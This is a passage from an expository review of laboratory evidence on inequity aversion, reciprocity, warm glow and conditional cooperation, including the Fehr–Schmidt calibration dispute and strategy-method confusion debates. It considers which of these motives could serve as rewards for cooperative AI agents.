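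A designer can get around this by treating beliefs as part of the state. The agent must then estimate what its partner expected, using past behaviour or messages. Economists avoid this step by studying only equilibria, where they assume that everyone's beliefs are correct. But agents in the middle of training are far from equilibrium, and their partners' policies keep changing. Training may also alter the agent's estimate instead of its behaviour, if believing that a partner was kind brings more reward than acting on an accurate belief.

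The simpler solution is to replace beliefs with something observable. Charness and Rabin's θ term needs only a yes-or-no judgement about whether the other player misbehaved. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* represents the player's emotional state as a single number, positive for gratitude and negative for resentment, which changes how the player values the other's payoff. If a designer updates such a number from other agents' actions and includes it in the state, the result is an ordinary reward. An agent built this way can respond to what its partner did and could have done, but it can't distinguish a partner who took a risk from one who was sure of being repaid unless the two behave differently.

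## How well inequity aversion fits people in experiments

Whether an inequity-averse player refuses a low offer or contributes to a common pot depends on their α and β. Economists have measured these weights in thousands of people. On average, people dislike both being behind and being ahead, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed. But the weights that fit someone's choices in one game poorly predict what the same person does in another.

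### Getting α and β from choices

In Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, responders in a £20 ultimatum game marked every possible whole-pound offer as acceptable or not. Suppose someone accepts £6 but refuses £5. The offer that this person values the same as a refusal lies somewhere in between, so take the midpoint, s = 5.5. Accepting s leaves the responder 20 − 2s behind, and refusing is worth 0, so

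s − α(20 − 2s) = 0, which gives α = s / (20 − 2s)

Here α is 5.5/9, or 0.61.

An ordinary dictator game can show only whether β is above or below 0.5. Blanco and colleagues therefore had dictators make 21 choices between keeping £20 while the other player got nothing and giving both players £x, with x running from 0 to 20. Suppose a dictator prefers the £20 to £9 each but prefers £10 each to the £20. This dictator is indifferent at about £9.50 each. Having £20 while the other player has nothing is worth 20 − 20β, so 20 − 20β is about 9.5 and β is about 0.525.

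Both example values are the medians in the study. The averages are less informative, at least for α. A responder who refuses everything below an equal split gets an α of 4.5, although the true value could be much higher. Eight of the 61 people in the analysis had this value, and they account for half of the average α of 1.18. Someone who accepts every offer gets an α of 0, although the true value could be negative.

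Responders who refuse out of revenge, and not because they dislike the gap, also get a higher α.

### The averages and the spread around them

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 289 estimates from 40 articles, 145 of α and 144 of β. They gave precise estimates more weight and accounted for similarity among estimates from the same study, which matters because one article supplied 21 values of α. The average α was 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642), and the average β was 0.331 (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396).

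These averages have been fairly stable as the collection grew. An earlier draft, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, had 85 estimates and averages of 0.426 and 0.290. Fehr and Charness cite a larger version, with 297 estimates from 41 articles, in which the averages are 0.434 and 0.337. The type of task makes a much bigger difference, as the figures from that version show:

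| | Average α | Average β |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.434 | 0.337 |
| Dictator experiments (one person decides) | 0.266 | 0.387 |
| Strategic games (other players' choices matter too) | 0.727 | 0.214 |

Nunnari and Pozzi think that α is higher in strategic games because it reflects reciprocity as well as a dislike of inequality. A designer who copies α from ultimatum games will therefore copy some of people's urge to retaliate, and the agent will apply it to every payoff gap, including gaps that nobody caused. For β, they suggest that people feel worse about being ahead when the outcome is entirely their own doing.

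Individual estimates range from −0.46 to 4.5 for α and from −2.12 to 0.97 for β. In 57 of the 145 cases, α was zero or negative. Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions rule out negative values and allow zero only for selfish players. Sampling error explains almost none of the variation in estimates. For α, about 42% of the variation is between estimates from the same study and 58% is between studies. Some of the variation is regional, with β averaging about 0.48 in studies from Southern Europe and about 0.28 in those from Northern Europe and the United States.

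The assumption that α is at least as large as β doesn't hold up well either. α was no larger than β in 83 of the 140 pairs of estimates. The literature also has few imprecise estimates with large negative values of α, which may reflect publication bias. Correcting for this lowers the average α to 0.340 and raises the average β to 0.400, which reverses their order. Nunnari and Pozzi don't find the evidence of bias compelling, partly because the usual experimental tasks can't produce some of the missing values. Still, the averages are too close to tell which is larger.

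A player with the average α of 0.467 would refuse any ultimatum offer below about 24% of the money, which is reasonably close to what people do. But the average β of 0.331 is below 0.5, so the player would give nothing in a dictator game, where real people typically give 20% to 30% on average. The player would also defect against a cooperator in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, where the threshold for β was 0.4, and contribute nothing to the public good, where it was 0.6. In the model, much of the giving and cooperation comes from people with a β well above average. A group of identical agents with the average human weights would therefore behave differently from an average group of people.

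### Right about groups, often wrong about individuals

Most early tests compared different groups playing different games. If, for example, 40% of one group seemed to have a high β and 40% of another cooperated, the match counted as support for the model. Blanco and colleagues ran a stricter test by having the same people play four games.

The experimenters recruited 72 non-economics students at Royal Holloway in London and dropped 11 whose answers switched back and forth. The remaining 61 played four games: the ultimatum game and modified dictator game described above, a public goods game, and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. In games with two roles, everyone played both, and nobody learned any results until the end.

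In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid £14 each and mutual defection £10 each, while a lone defector got £17 and the cooperator £7. In the public goods game, two players had £10 each and every pound contributed returned 70p to both. With the α and β from the first two games, Blanco and colleagues could predict choices in the others, and also the offers that people made as proposers:

| Decision | Prediction | People predicted and observed to do this | Who actually did it |
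|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer | Offer half if β is above 0.5 | 33 predicted, 29 observed | 18 of 33 with high β, 11 of 26 with low β |
| Public goods | Contribute nothing if β is below 0.3 | 20 predicted, 17 observed | 7 of 20 with low β, 10 of 41 with high β |
| First move in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate if α is below 0.52 | 30 predicted, 21 observed | 10 of 30 with low α, 11 of 31 with high α |
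| Reply to a cooperator | Defect if β is below 0.3 | 20 predicted, 38 observed | 16 of 20 with low β, 22 of 41 with high β |

In the first two rows, the model is about right on how many people made each choice but mostly wrong on which people did. Of the 20 people it predicted would contribute nothing, 13 contributed something. The same problem is even clearer in the third row, where people with low and high α were almost equally likely to cooperate. (That prediction also assumes that first movers knew how β was distributed in the group.) In the last row, far more people defected than the model predicted, but people with a low β were more likely to defect, as predicted, though this difference was on the edge of statistical significance.

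Noise could explain some of the mismatch, because people made most of these decisions only once, but it can't explain all of it, because other decisions were clearly related. People who rewarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also made higher ultimatum offers (a correlation of 0.49), cooperated more as first movers (0.43) and contributed more to the public good (0.41), but α had a correlation of only 0.07 with contributions and −0.03 with first moves. About a third of the group behaved consistently across four decisions. Nine people cooperated or offered an equal split every time, and eleven never did. Blanco and colleagues suspect that these people were following or breaking a norm that α and β don't capture, such as tit-for-tat.

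None of this is visible in the pooled data. When Blanco and colleagues fitted a single α and β to everyone's choices at once, they got 0.91 and 0.38, close to the averages of 0.85 and 0.315 that Fehr and Schmidt originally assumed. The fitted model also matched the choices significantly better than a model of purely selfish players. Their explanation is that the formula stands in for different motives in different games, and that a person can have one of these motives strongly without having the others.

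Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter (2015), in *Stated and Revealed Inequality Aversion in Three Subject Pools*, repeated the measurements of α and β with 717 people: students in Nottingham, students in Izmir in Turkey, and American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The median β was close to that in the London study. It was 0.525 in Nottingham and on Mechanical Turk, the same as in London, and 0.575 in Izmir. The median α was lower than London's 0.61 in all three groups, at 0.41 on Mechanical Turk, 0.27 in Nottingham and 0.03 in Izmir. In each group, more than half of the participants had an α smaller than their β.

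The Izmir figures need some caution because only 45% of the students there gave answers consistent enough to yield both weights, compared with more than 80% in each of the other groups. The α values of those who did were also unusually split, with 59% below 0.4 and 24% at the maximum of 4.5. Beranek and colleagues think some students may have misunderstood the tasks, but can't rule out a real difference between societies.

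Participants also rated how satisfied they would be with various splits of money in everyday disputes, such as one over the proceeds of an invention. Between 77% and 87% of each group disliked being behind at least as much as being ahead, as Fehr and Schmidt had originally assumed. Fehr and Schmidt had based their assumption on an earlier study of this kind, which asked about satisfaction and involved no real money. But satisfaction ratings were only weakly related to choices, with a correlation of 0.13 for being behind and 0.28 for being ahead. People can hate getting the smaller share and still take the money, which would explain why α looks large in ratings and small in many people's choices.

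### Equality or a larger total?

The previous section described Charness and Rabin's alternative, in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever has least. Their experiments, which Fehr and Charness review, include some simple choices that don't fit inequity aversion. In one, the chooser gets 400 either way and decides whether the other person gets 400 or 750. The model predicts that anyone with a positive α will choose 400 each, but 69% gave the other person 750.

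That choice costs the chooser nothing, so selfishness could also explain it. In a more informative second choice, the chooser can take 400 and give the other person 400, or take 375 and give the other person 750. Half of the participants gave up 25 so that the other person could gain 350, even though this left them well behind. Charness and Rabin's formula can explain this with a weight of only 1/15 on the payoff of a person who is ahead, but Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot explain it with any positive α.

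Engelmann and Strobel (2004) tested inequity aversion against concern for the total payoff and for the worst-off person, using about 380 economics and business students. Each student chose among divisions of money between three people, and the student's own payoff was the same in every option. The total payoff and the worst-off person's payoff both substantially influenced the choices, but inequality as Fehr and Schmidt or Bolton and Ockenfels define it had no significant effect.

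Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2006) replied that economics students are unusual. They gave similar choices to students of other subjects and to junior employees of banks and other financial firms. Most economics and business students preferred the larger total to equality, while most of the others preferred equality. This supports inequity aversion as a description of many people, but a study's conclusion about which motive matters can depend on whom the researchers recruited.

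### The dispute over calibration

Fehr and Schmidt's original paper did more than propose a formula. It also assumed a particular mix of people, and this became the subject of a long and bad-tempered argument that began with Shaked (2005), *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*. The original mix is on the left, and the one that Fehr and Schmidt used in three later papers on contracts is on the right:

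| Original mix | Share | Later mix | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 0 | 30% | α = 0, β = 0 | 60% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 30% | α = 2, β = 0.6 | 40% |
| α = 1, β = 0.6 | 30% | | |
| α = 4, β = 0.6 | 10% | | |

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, objected that many other mixes would fit the ultimatum data as well as the original. They also accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the numbers when new data required it. They argued that if 40% of people are inequity averse, about 40% should act that way at every stage of a contract experiment. If the proportion is different at one stage, they said, the theory has failed and can't be used to explain the next.

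Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed their mix was the only possible one. They had described their exercise as a rough first check of whether one set of weights could be consistent with several games. They later used the simpler mix because solving the contract games with four types of player would have been extremely tedious, and they used the same one in all three papers. They also rejected the idea that a theory fails if some individuals deviate from it, because no theory of social behaviour would survive that standard.

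To show that the simpler mix was still useful, they cited an experiment in which an employer offers a wage, a worker chooses how hard to work, and the employer can then pay a bonus. The model predicted an average wage of 15.0, effort of 5.4 and bonus of 6.2. The observed averages were 15.0, 5.2 and 10.4, so the model predicted wages and effort very well but bonuses poorly.

Eckel and Gintis, in *Blaming the messenger*, also defended the evidence for inequity aversion. Binmore and Shaked, in their rejoinder to *Experimental Economics*, answered that neither reply had disputed the facts in their critique. They also stressed the effect of experience. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, somewhat fewer than half of the players defect at first, but about 90% do after about ten trials. Binmore and Shaked prefer to explain behaviour by social norms that people bring into the laboratory and abandon if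 the norms don't suit the game. Fehr and Schmidt object that, without a theory of which norm applies when, this explanation can fit any result after the fact. They attribute the similar decline in cooperation in public goods games to a few selfish players.

Later measurements support part of the original mix. Its average β of 0.315 is very close to the 0.331 in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, but its average α of 0.85 is almost twice as high as theirs. The mix also assumes that people with a high α tend to have a high β, but the individual-level studies found hardly any relationship between the two. Binmore and Shaked were right that the ultimatum game alone couldn't justify the mix.

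### Choices that change with the setting

Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends only on final payoffs, so adding options a person doesn't want shouldn't change their choice. John List tested this in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007). When dictators could only give or keep, about 70% gave something. When they could also take up to $5 from the other player, only about 10% gave anything. Under the formula, someone who prefers giving to keeping must also prefer keeping to taking, so the option to take shouldn't have changed what the givers did. Nicholas Bardsley's experiments with taking (2008) support the same conclusion, and Blanco and colleagues cite them as evidence that people see dictator games with and without taking as fundamentally different problems. A β estimated from a game without taking may therefore be a poor basis for an agent that can take things from others.

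People also give less when they can avoid finding out what their choice does to someone else. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang had dictators choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the other player, and $5 each. About three quarters chose $5 each. In another version, dictators saw only their own payoffs. The other player's payoffs were either the same as before or swapped, with equal probability. Dictators could click to find out which, for free, but nearly half didn't.

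Inequity aversion can't explain why some dictators don't click to see what the other person would get. A dictator with a β above 0.2 prefers $5 each to $6 for themselves and $1 for the other person, and does better on average by clicking, since the information is free and may change the choice. Some people who choose the equal split when they know the consequences seem to care more about not looking selfish, to themselves or to others, than about equality.

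People also don't always consider an equal split fair. Equality is a natural standard when the experimenter hands out the money and assigns the roles at random, but less so when people have worked for the money. In a study by Cappelen and colleagues (2007), which Fehr and Charness discuss, participants invested money at a rate of return that was high or low by luck. Pairs then pooled what they had produced, and each member proposed a division. Suppose one person invests 100 at a return of 4 and the other invests 50 at a return of 2, so they produce 400 and 100. Someone who always wants equality would give each 250. Someone who rewards investment but not luck would divide the 500 two to one, giving about 333 and 167. Someone who thinks people should keep what they produce would leave it at 400 and 100.

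Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5% of participants held the first view, 38.1% the second and 18.4% the third. In a later study with Norwegian and German students, the shares were 22.5%, 42.5% and 35%. Someone who keeps 400 may therefore care a great deal about fairness but disagree with the experimenter about what it requires. A designer also has to decide which inequalities count before adding a penalty for inequality to an agent's reward.

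### How many people hold which preference

Fehr and Charness also compare studies that sort people into types by the signs of their weights. Most use a test by Kerschbamer (2015), in which people choose repeatedly between an equal split and an unequal one. The unequal split puts them ahead in some choices and behind in others, and its cost to them varies. Altruistic people value the other person's payoff in at least one of these positions and never want to reduce it. Inequality-averse people want to raise the other person's payoff when ahead and lower it when behind.

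| | Altruistic | Inequality averse | Envious or spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five student samples | 28–50% | 7–12% | 2–10% | 29–58% |
| Four surveys of broader populations | 12–47% | 23–68% | 8–14% | 5–20% |

Students supply most of the laboratory evidence, but judging by these samples, inequality aversion is a minority preference among them and often the most common one in the wider population. Nunnari and Pozzi, however, found no significant difference in average α or β between students and others, though they had few studies of non-students.

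The broader surveys also differ a lot from one another. Inequality-averse people made up 65% and 68% of a German panel in two rounds of testing, 42% of an American sample and 23% of a Danish one. Three other studies used an algorithm to find the groups instead of defining them in advance. In each study, it found inequality-averse, altruistic and mostly selfish groups. The inequality-averse group was the largest, at 37% in Denmark and 51% and 46% in two Swiss samples. Altruists made up 30% to 34%, and mostly selfish people 15% to 33%.

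These labels describe the direction of a preference but not its strength. Someone with a β of 0.1 can count as inequality averse in Kerschbamer's test and still defect in every dilemma in the previous section. A population could therefore cooperate very little even if two thirds of its members are inequality averse.

Recent evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Do risk time and social preferences predict sustainable behavior*, a meta-analysis published in *Ecological Economics* in April 2026, covers social preferences in general, not just inequity aversion. It reports that people with stronger prosocial preferences are more likely to act in environmentally friendly ways and donate to environmental causes. The overall link between preferences measured in the laboratory and sustainable behaviour is modest. For prosocial preferences, the link is stronger when researchers measure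 them in the field or describe the choices in terms of real-world effects.

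## Laboratory evidence on reciprocity, warm glow and conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperation is a pattern of behaviour that can result from reciprocity, inequity aversion, copying the other players or misreading the rules. Reciprocity and warm glow are motives, so an experiment on either has to change something that is relevant only to that motive and keep everything else the same.

For the designer of an agent, a pattern of behaviour is a policy, which the agent can learn by imitation. A reward function has to represent a person's motive, meaning what the person wants, which also applies in situations that nobody has tested.

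### The strategy method

In an ordinary public goods game, a player may contribute little because they don't want to contribute, or because they want to match the others and expect little from them. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used the strategy method to remove expectations from the decision.

Forty-four students in Zurich played a four-player game. Each player had 20 tokens, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 to each player. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table with what they would contribute for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll selected one member of each group whose table would count, while the ordinary contributions counted for the other three. If those three had contributed 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the average was 6, and the fourth student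 contributed the amount written next to 6.

Any row could therefore cost real money. The students played only once, so nobody had a reputation to protect. Someone who wanted only money should have written 0 in all 21 rows, and 13 students (30%) did. Another 22 (50%) contributed more when the others contributed more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and the other 18 mostly entered less than the others' average. Six students (14%) roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The last three fit none of these categories.

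Fischbacher and colleagues used these tables to explain why contributions usually decline when people play repeatedly. Suppose a group has one free-rider and three players who each contribute the average of what the others gave in the previous round. The three start at 10 tokens. Each sees contributions of 10, 10 and 0, and so contributes 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, then 3.0. After five such rounds they contribute 1.3, although nobody's preferences have changed. Real conditional cooperators tend to give a bit less than the others, which speeds up the decline.

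The pattern has held up very well in replications. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and classified everyone by the same criteria, because earlier researchers had used inconsistent ones. Conditional cooperators were the most common type, free-riders were also common, and people who contributed a fixed positive amount regardless of what others did were very rare.

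Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) point out in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* that neither simple altruism nor warm glow fits the evidence well, because both predict fixed contributions in this game.

### Cooperating with computers

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) gave people the same kind of table but told them that their other group members were computers. Nobody else gained from a contribution, so anyone who understood the game and cared only about people should have contributed nothing. About half still cooperated conditionally, roughly the same share as in experiments with human groups. The conditional cooperators were also more likely than the free-riders to misunderstand the game. Ferraro and Vossler (2010) had found a similar distribution of types with computerized partners.

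Confusion could easily produce this pattern. A participant who mistakenly thinks that contributions pay off only if enough others contribute has a reason to respond to what others do. The table requires 21 answers, which may encourage the mistake by implying that the answers should differ. The standard instructions also use the word "invest", which sounds like a risky venture that depends on other investors.

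These two studies had only 40 and 72 participants, and each compared its results with those of different people in earlier experiments. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) had 845 people in Lausanne fill in the table twice, once for human groupmates and once for computers that contributed at random:

| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
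| Free-riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution, as a share of the tokens | 34% | 30% |

Just 7% of participants both cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing to computers, as a well-informed person who cared about fairness would. When every row of the table started at zero, 70% still changed some of the zeros to give money to computers, so the result didn't depend on people feeling they had to fill blank boxes.

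The 7% leaves out people who care about fairness but misunderstand the game, so it does not estimate how many people have a social preference. These people contribute in both versions, and the study classes them as confused or irrational. The study also accepts that people may cooperate with a computer out of a habit from everyday life. But a habit that operates when nobody can benefit is again a policy, and it is no more useful than confusion to a designer writing a reward.

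### Splitting the pattern into causes

Katuščák and Miklánek avoided the problem of computerized partners by using human groups throughout. Every contribution benefited real people, and only the origin of the other members' contributions changed between versions. In the last version, participants filled in their tables according to random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution.

| The other members' contributions come from | The participant responds to | Explanations that remain |
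|---|---|---|
| Their own decisions | Their average contribution | Reciprocity, conformity, inequity aversion, confusion |
| Decisions by people in other groups | Their average contribution | Conformity, inequity aversion, confusion |
| A random draw | Their average contribution | Inequity aversion, confusion |
| A random draw | The average of three unrelated random numbers | Confusion |

Conformity here means following what other people do, regardless of the payoffs. "Confusion" includes anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a decision. Comparing the first two rows isolates reciprocity. When group members have no say over their own contributions, there is no kindness to repay, but the payoffs and the example set by real people stay the same.

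Participants responded strongly even to unrelated random numbers. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute about two thirds of conditional cooperation to confusion and anchoring, a quarter to inequity aversion, a tenth to conformity and almost none to reciprocity. When they repeated the first and last versions with separate groups, the share for confusion and anchoring was 59%, and 45% among those who clearly understood the instructions. These percentages assume that the effects of the causes simply add together, which may not be true, but the ranking fits other evidence.

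In *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems*, Gavassa Pérez (2022) estimated each participant's preferences from ultimatum, dictator and reciprocity games, then used them to predict that person's contribution table in a two-player public goods game. Participants also rated the morality of every combination of contributions from −50 to +50. The best explanations of the tables were inequity aversion, concern for the worst-off player, and a rule of avoiding whatever the participant had rated as blameworthy. Reciprocity didn't explain contributions in this social dilemma and helped only in a second game, where contributing also paid off for the contributor.

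### The replies

Explaining the selfish optimum to participants should remove any confusion about it. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told about half of their 93 participants in Munich that contributing nothing maximizes a player's own income whatever the others do, and explained why. Of those who read this, 66.7% were conditional cooperators, compared with 60.4% of those with standard instructions. Ordinary contributions averaged 8.0 tokens with the explanation and 9.2 without it, but the difference was not significant.

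This rules out the idea that people contribute mainly because they don't know how to be selfish. It doesn't rule out a moderate role for confusion. The experiment could reliably detect only a drop in contributions of about 3.8 tokens (41%) or more, so it would probably have missed the effect if confusion produced a quarter of all contributions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained participants more thoroughly and let them continue only after they had answered the quiz questions correctly. The mix of behavioural types then differed significantly between human and computerized groups, and people contributed more to humans. Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms explain most of what people still gave to computers.

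Two replies followed within months. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) object mainly to how Wang and colleagues measured understanding. Wang and colleagues had asked how much a selfish player should contribute when the others contribute 30, and at most 4% got it wrong. They had also asked the question from the 2016 study, whether a selfish player's best contribution in a round depends on what the others contribute, and 74% got it wrong in their second experiment. Strømland and colleagues think some of these people believed their own contribution could influence the others within the same round. They also cite an earlier experiment in which about 40% of 2,042 people failed a question much like the easier one.

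Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that the experiment had no comparison group with ordinary training, so it can't show that the extra training reduced confusion. Wang and colleagues answered in *Reply to Strømland et al* that researchers should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

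These studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues and the Lausanne study both found that people give more to humans than to computers, so confusion can't be the whole explanation. They also found that many people give to computers, so a contribution table is a poor measure of concern for others. Katuščák and Miklánek's estimate of 45% for confusion among people who understood the instructions is probably the most useful, since it doesn't depend on how participants feel about computers.

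Researchers also disagree about why contributions decline in repeated games. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, varied whether players could see their own payoffs and whether they could see others' contributions. Contributions fell most when players saw their payoffs, whether or not they also saw others' contributions. This suggests that players were learning how to earn more rather than reacting to free-riders. More than half also said they wanted to make as much money as possible. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reach the same conclusion from 237 published games. By contrast, *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared ordinary play with a low-information version and found that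 simple learning couldn't reproduce the usual decline.

The table can also make people look less cooperative than they are. Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, found that people's conditional choices in a prisoner's dilemma were more selfish than their choices in ordinary play, given what they expected of the other player. The difference came entirely from conditional cooperators who expected little cooperation.

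### The same outcome with different intentions

Public goods games may be poor tests of reciprocity, because players usually contribute at the same time and can't respond to one particular person. In better tests, one player does something to another, who then responds, and the experimenter changes what the first player could have intended without changing the payoffs.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, varied the proposer's alternatives in ultimatum games. One option was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. Responders refused this offer 44% of the time when the other option was 5 each, and 18% of the time when both options were 8–2, so that the proposer had no real choice.

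Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that anyone with an α above 1/3 will refuse the 8–2 offer in both versions. The estimated share of people with an α that high would be 44% from the first version alone and 18% from the second. The extra refusals in the first version are a response to the proposer's choice, which supports Nunnari and Pozzi's view that α partly measures reciprocity in games like this.

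Fehr and Charness describe another method, used by Offerman (2002), in which either the first player or a random device chose a move that helped or hurt a second player. The second player could then give up one unit to raise or lower the first player's payoff by four.

| | The first player chose | A random device chose |
|---|---|---|
| Responders who rewarded a helpful move | 75% | 50% |
| Responders who punished a hurtful move | 83% | 17% |

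The difference for hurtful moves is large and statistically significant. The difference for helpful moves is not significant, but with only 12 observations the test could easily have missed a real effect. Offerman also measured emotions and found that deliberate harm made people much angrier than accidental harm, while a deliberate favour pleased them about as much as an accidental one.

Half of the responders rewarded a favour even though nobody had chosen to do it. Inequity aversion can explain this, but reciprocity can't. Giving up one unit to raise the other player's payoff by four narrows the gap between them by five, so it is worthwhile for a responder who is far enough ahead and has a β above 0.2.

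Charness found the same asymmetry in experiments where a worker receives a wage and then chooses how hard to work. Higher wages led to more effort whether an employer or a random device had set them. At low wages, workers put in less effort if the employer had set the wage, but at high wages the source made little difference. Much of what looks like gratitude in such experiments therefore seems to be a response to the money itself. Falk and Fischbacher, however, report an experiment in which both rewards and punishments were significantly weaker when the first moves were random, although most people still responded to some extent.

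Fehr and Charness offer several reasons why kindness is harder to provoke than anger. People may feel losses more strongly than gains. They may take some kindness for granted, so receiving it has little effect. The motive for a generous act can also be unclear, since an employer, for example, might pay well just to get more work.

Field experiments on pay are consistent with the last explanation. Kube, Maréchal and Puppe hired people for a three-hour job and surprised some with a €7 bonus and others with a thermos worth €7. The cash raised productivity by about 5% and the thermos by about 25%. In another of their experiments, workers who expected €15 an hour and got €10 produced 21% less, while workers who got €20 produced about as much as those who got €15.

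Some experiments find little reciprocity. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (1998) found that participants cared strongly about how the money was divided, but showed no positive reciprocity and only weak negative reciprocity. Fehr and Charness attribute this to the design, which required participants to infer one another's intentions from a complicated payoff table. They may be right, but people outside the laboratory often have to infer intentions from complicated evidence too. In a representative Dutch sample, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2011) found that inequity aversion generally mattered more than intentions. Anthropologists have found that intentions affect moral judgements less in many non-Western societies than in Western ones.

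A random device isolates responsibility, but it doesn't show whether a responder wants to punish the unkind act or dislikes the sort of person who might do it. The two reactions imply different rewards for an agent that meets the same partner again, because a judgement about character carries over to the next encounter. Most experimenters have also decided which acts are kind without asking the participants. If participants don't see a high wage as kind, their failure to repay it doesn't show whether they would repay kindness.

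Another possible explanation for apparent positive reciprocity is guilt aversion, the wish not to fall short of what someone expects. Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) tested this with a lost wallet game. The finder could keep the money or return the wallet, and the owner could then pay a reward. Owners paid more when they thought the finder expected more. Guilt could explain this, but so could a shared norm about rewards that shaped both payments and expectations. Neither guilt nor a norm of rewarding finders can explain the refusals and punishments in the other experiments, so the evidence for negative reciprocity is easier to interpret.

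### Gifts that change nothing for the recipient

People may give to charity because they care about its work or because they enjoy giving. Crumpler and Grossman (2008) separated these motives in *An experimental test of warm glow giving*. Each participant had $10 and chose a charity, which was going to receive $10 from the experimenters. For every dollar the participant gave, the experimenters gave a dollar less, so the charity always received exactly $10. The instructions made this clear. About 57% of participants still gave something, and the average gift was 20% of their money.

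Concern for the charity's income can't explain those gifts, because the income never changed. But the gifts saved the experimenters money, so some participants may have been generous or polite to them. Others may have wanted to look generous, or may have overlooked the offset, much as participants in public goods games overlook that contributing loses them money. The experiment can't show how much of ordinary giving comes from warm glow, because it removes the main competing reason to give.

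Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) addressed that question in *Why Do People Give?* They measured crowding out, the amount by which people cut their gifts when someone else takes money from them and gives it to the same cause. A pure altruist cuts their gift by the full amount taken, while a donor with some warm glow cuts it by less. Earlier experiments had each measured crowding out at only one level of giving by others.

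A single measurement of crowding out can mislead. Suppose a donor's utility is the logarithm of their own spending, plus the logarithm of the cause's total, plus one tenth of the logarithm of their own gift. If the donor has $46 and others give $4, the best gift is about $22.40. If a tax moves $6 of the donor's money to the cause, the best gift falls to about $16.85, a drop equal to 92% of the tax. The donor therefore looks almost like a pure altruist, even though their utility depends partly on their own gift.

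Now suppose the donor has $26 and others give $24. The best gift is $6, and the same $6 tax lowers it to about $3.33, a crowding out of only 44%. The donor's preferences are the same in both cases, but extra money is less useful to the cause when others have already given a lot, while the pleasure of giving doesn't depend on what others give. Warm glow therefore shows up mainly when others give a lot, and an experiment with little outside giving can miss it.

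Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues measured crowding out at a low and a high level. It was smaller at the high level, as a mixture of altruism and warm glow predicts. But warm glow was weak, and concern for the recipient explained most of the giving. Each participant could help one particular child whose home had been damaged by fire. Concern for the result may be unusually strong in that setting and weaker for a large charity or a pot of tokens. The method also counts any reason to prefer one's own gift to someone else's as warm glow, including a sense of duty.

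Contributions to public goods are less sensitive to the benefit they produce. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that people didn't contribute significantly more when each contribution produced a larger benefit, even in versions where the beneficiaries were passive. An altruist should have given more. Where contributors share in the benefit, the result doesn't favour warm glow either, because a higher return makes contributing cheaper and should therefore raise contributions from people who enjoy giving.

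### Which of these could be a reward

Conditional cooperation is the best established of the three as a behaviour but the weakest candidate for a motive, because participants in the experiments cooperate conditionally out of confusion, inequity aversion and some conformity, and show almost no separate wish to match others. An agent rewarded for matching others' contributions would also receive the maximum reward when everyone contributes nothing.

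For a designer who wants an agent to cooperate, the motive with the strongest laboratory support is negative reciprocity, the wish to harm someone who has deliberately done harm. It persists when experimenters hold the payoffs fixed and mostly disappears when nobody is responsible for the harm. The evidence for returning kindness is less consistent. Crumpler and Grossman's participants probably felt some warm glow, but warm glow is weak when people can also affect the result.

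## Simulations in simple games and resource-sharing tasks

AI researchers began with inequity aversion rather than reciprocity, and used it to divide computing work. *Homo Egualis Reinforcement Learning Agents for Load Balancing* (Verbeeck, Parent and Nowé, 2002) describes a group of agents that sends jobs to processors and performs only as well as its worst-off member. A "homo egualis" is a player with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences.

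Suppose two agents share a fast processor and a slow one, and each does best on the fast one if the other stays off it. This game has two equilibria, each favouring a different agent. Ordinary learners settle on one and stay there. Verbeeck and colleagues instead wanted a "periodical policy", in which the agents spend a while in one equilibrium and then switch to the other, so that their payoffs even out. An agent that dislikes being ahead has a reason to give up the fast processor for a time.

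The agents found such a policy even though jobs arrived at random and rewards came late. They only had to send each other their results occasionally. When the jobs were small, they learned good probabilities for choosing processors without any communication.

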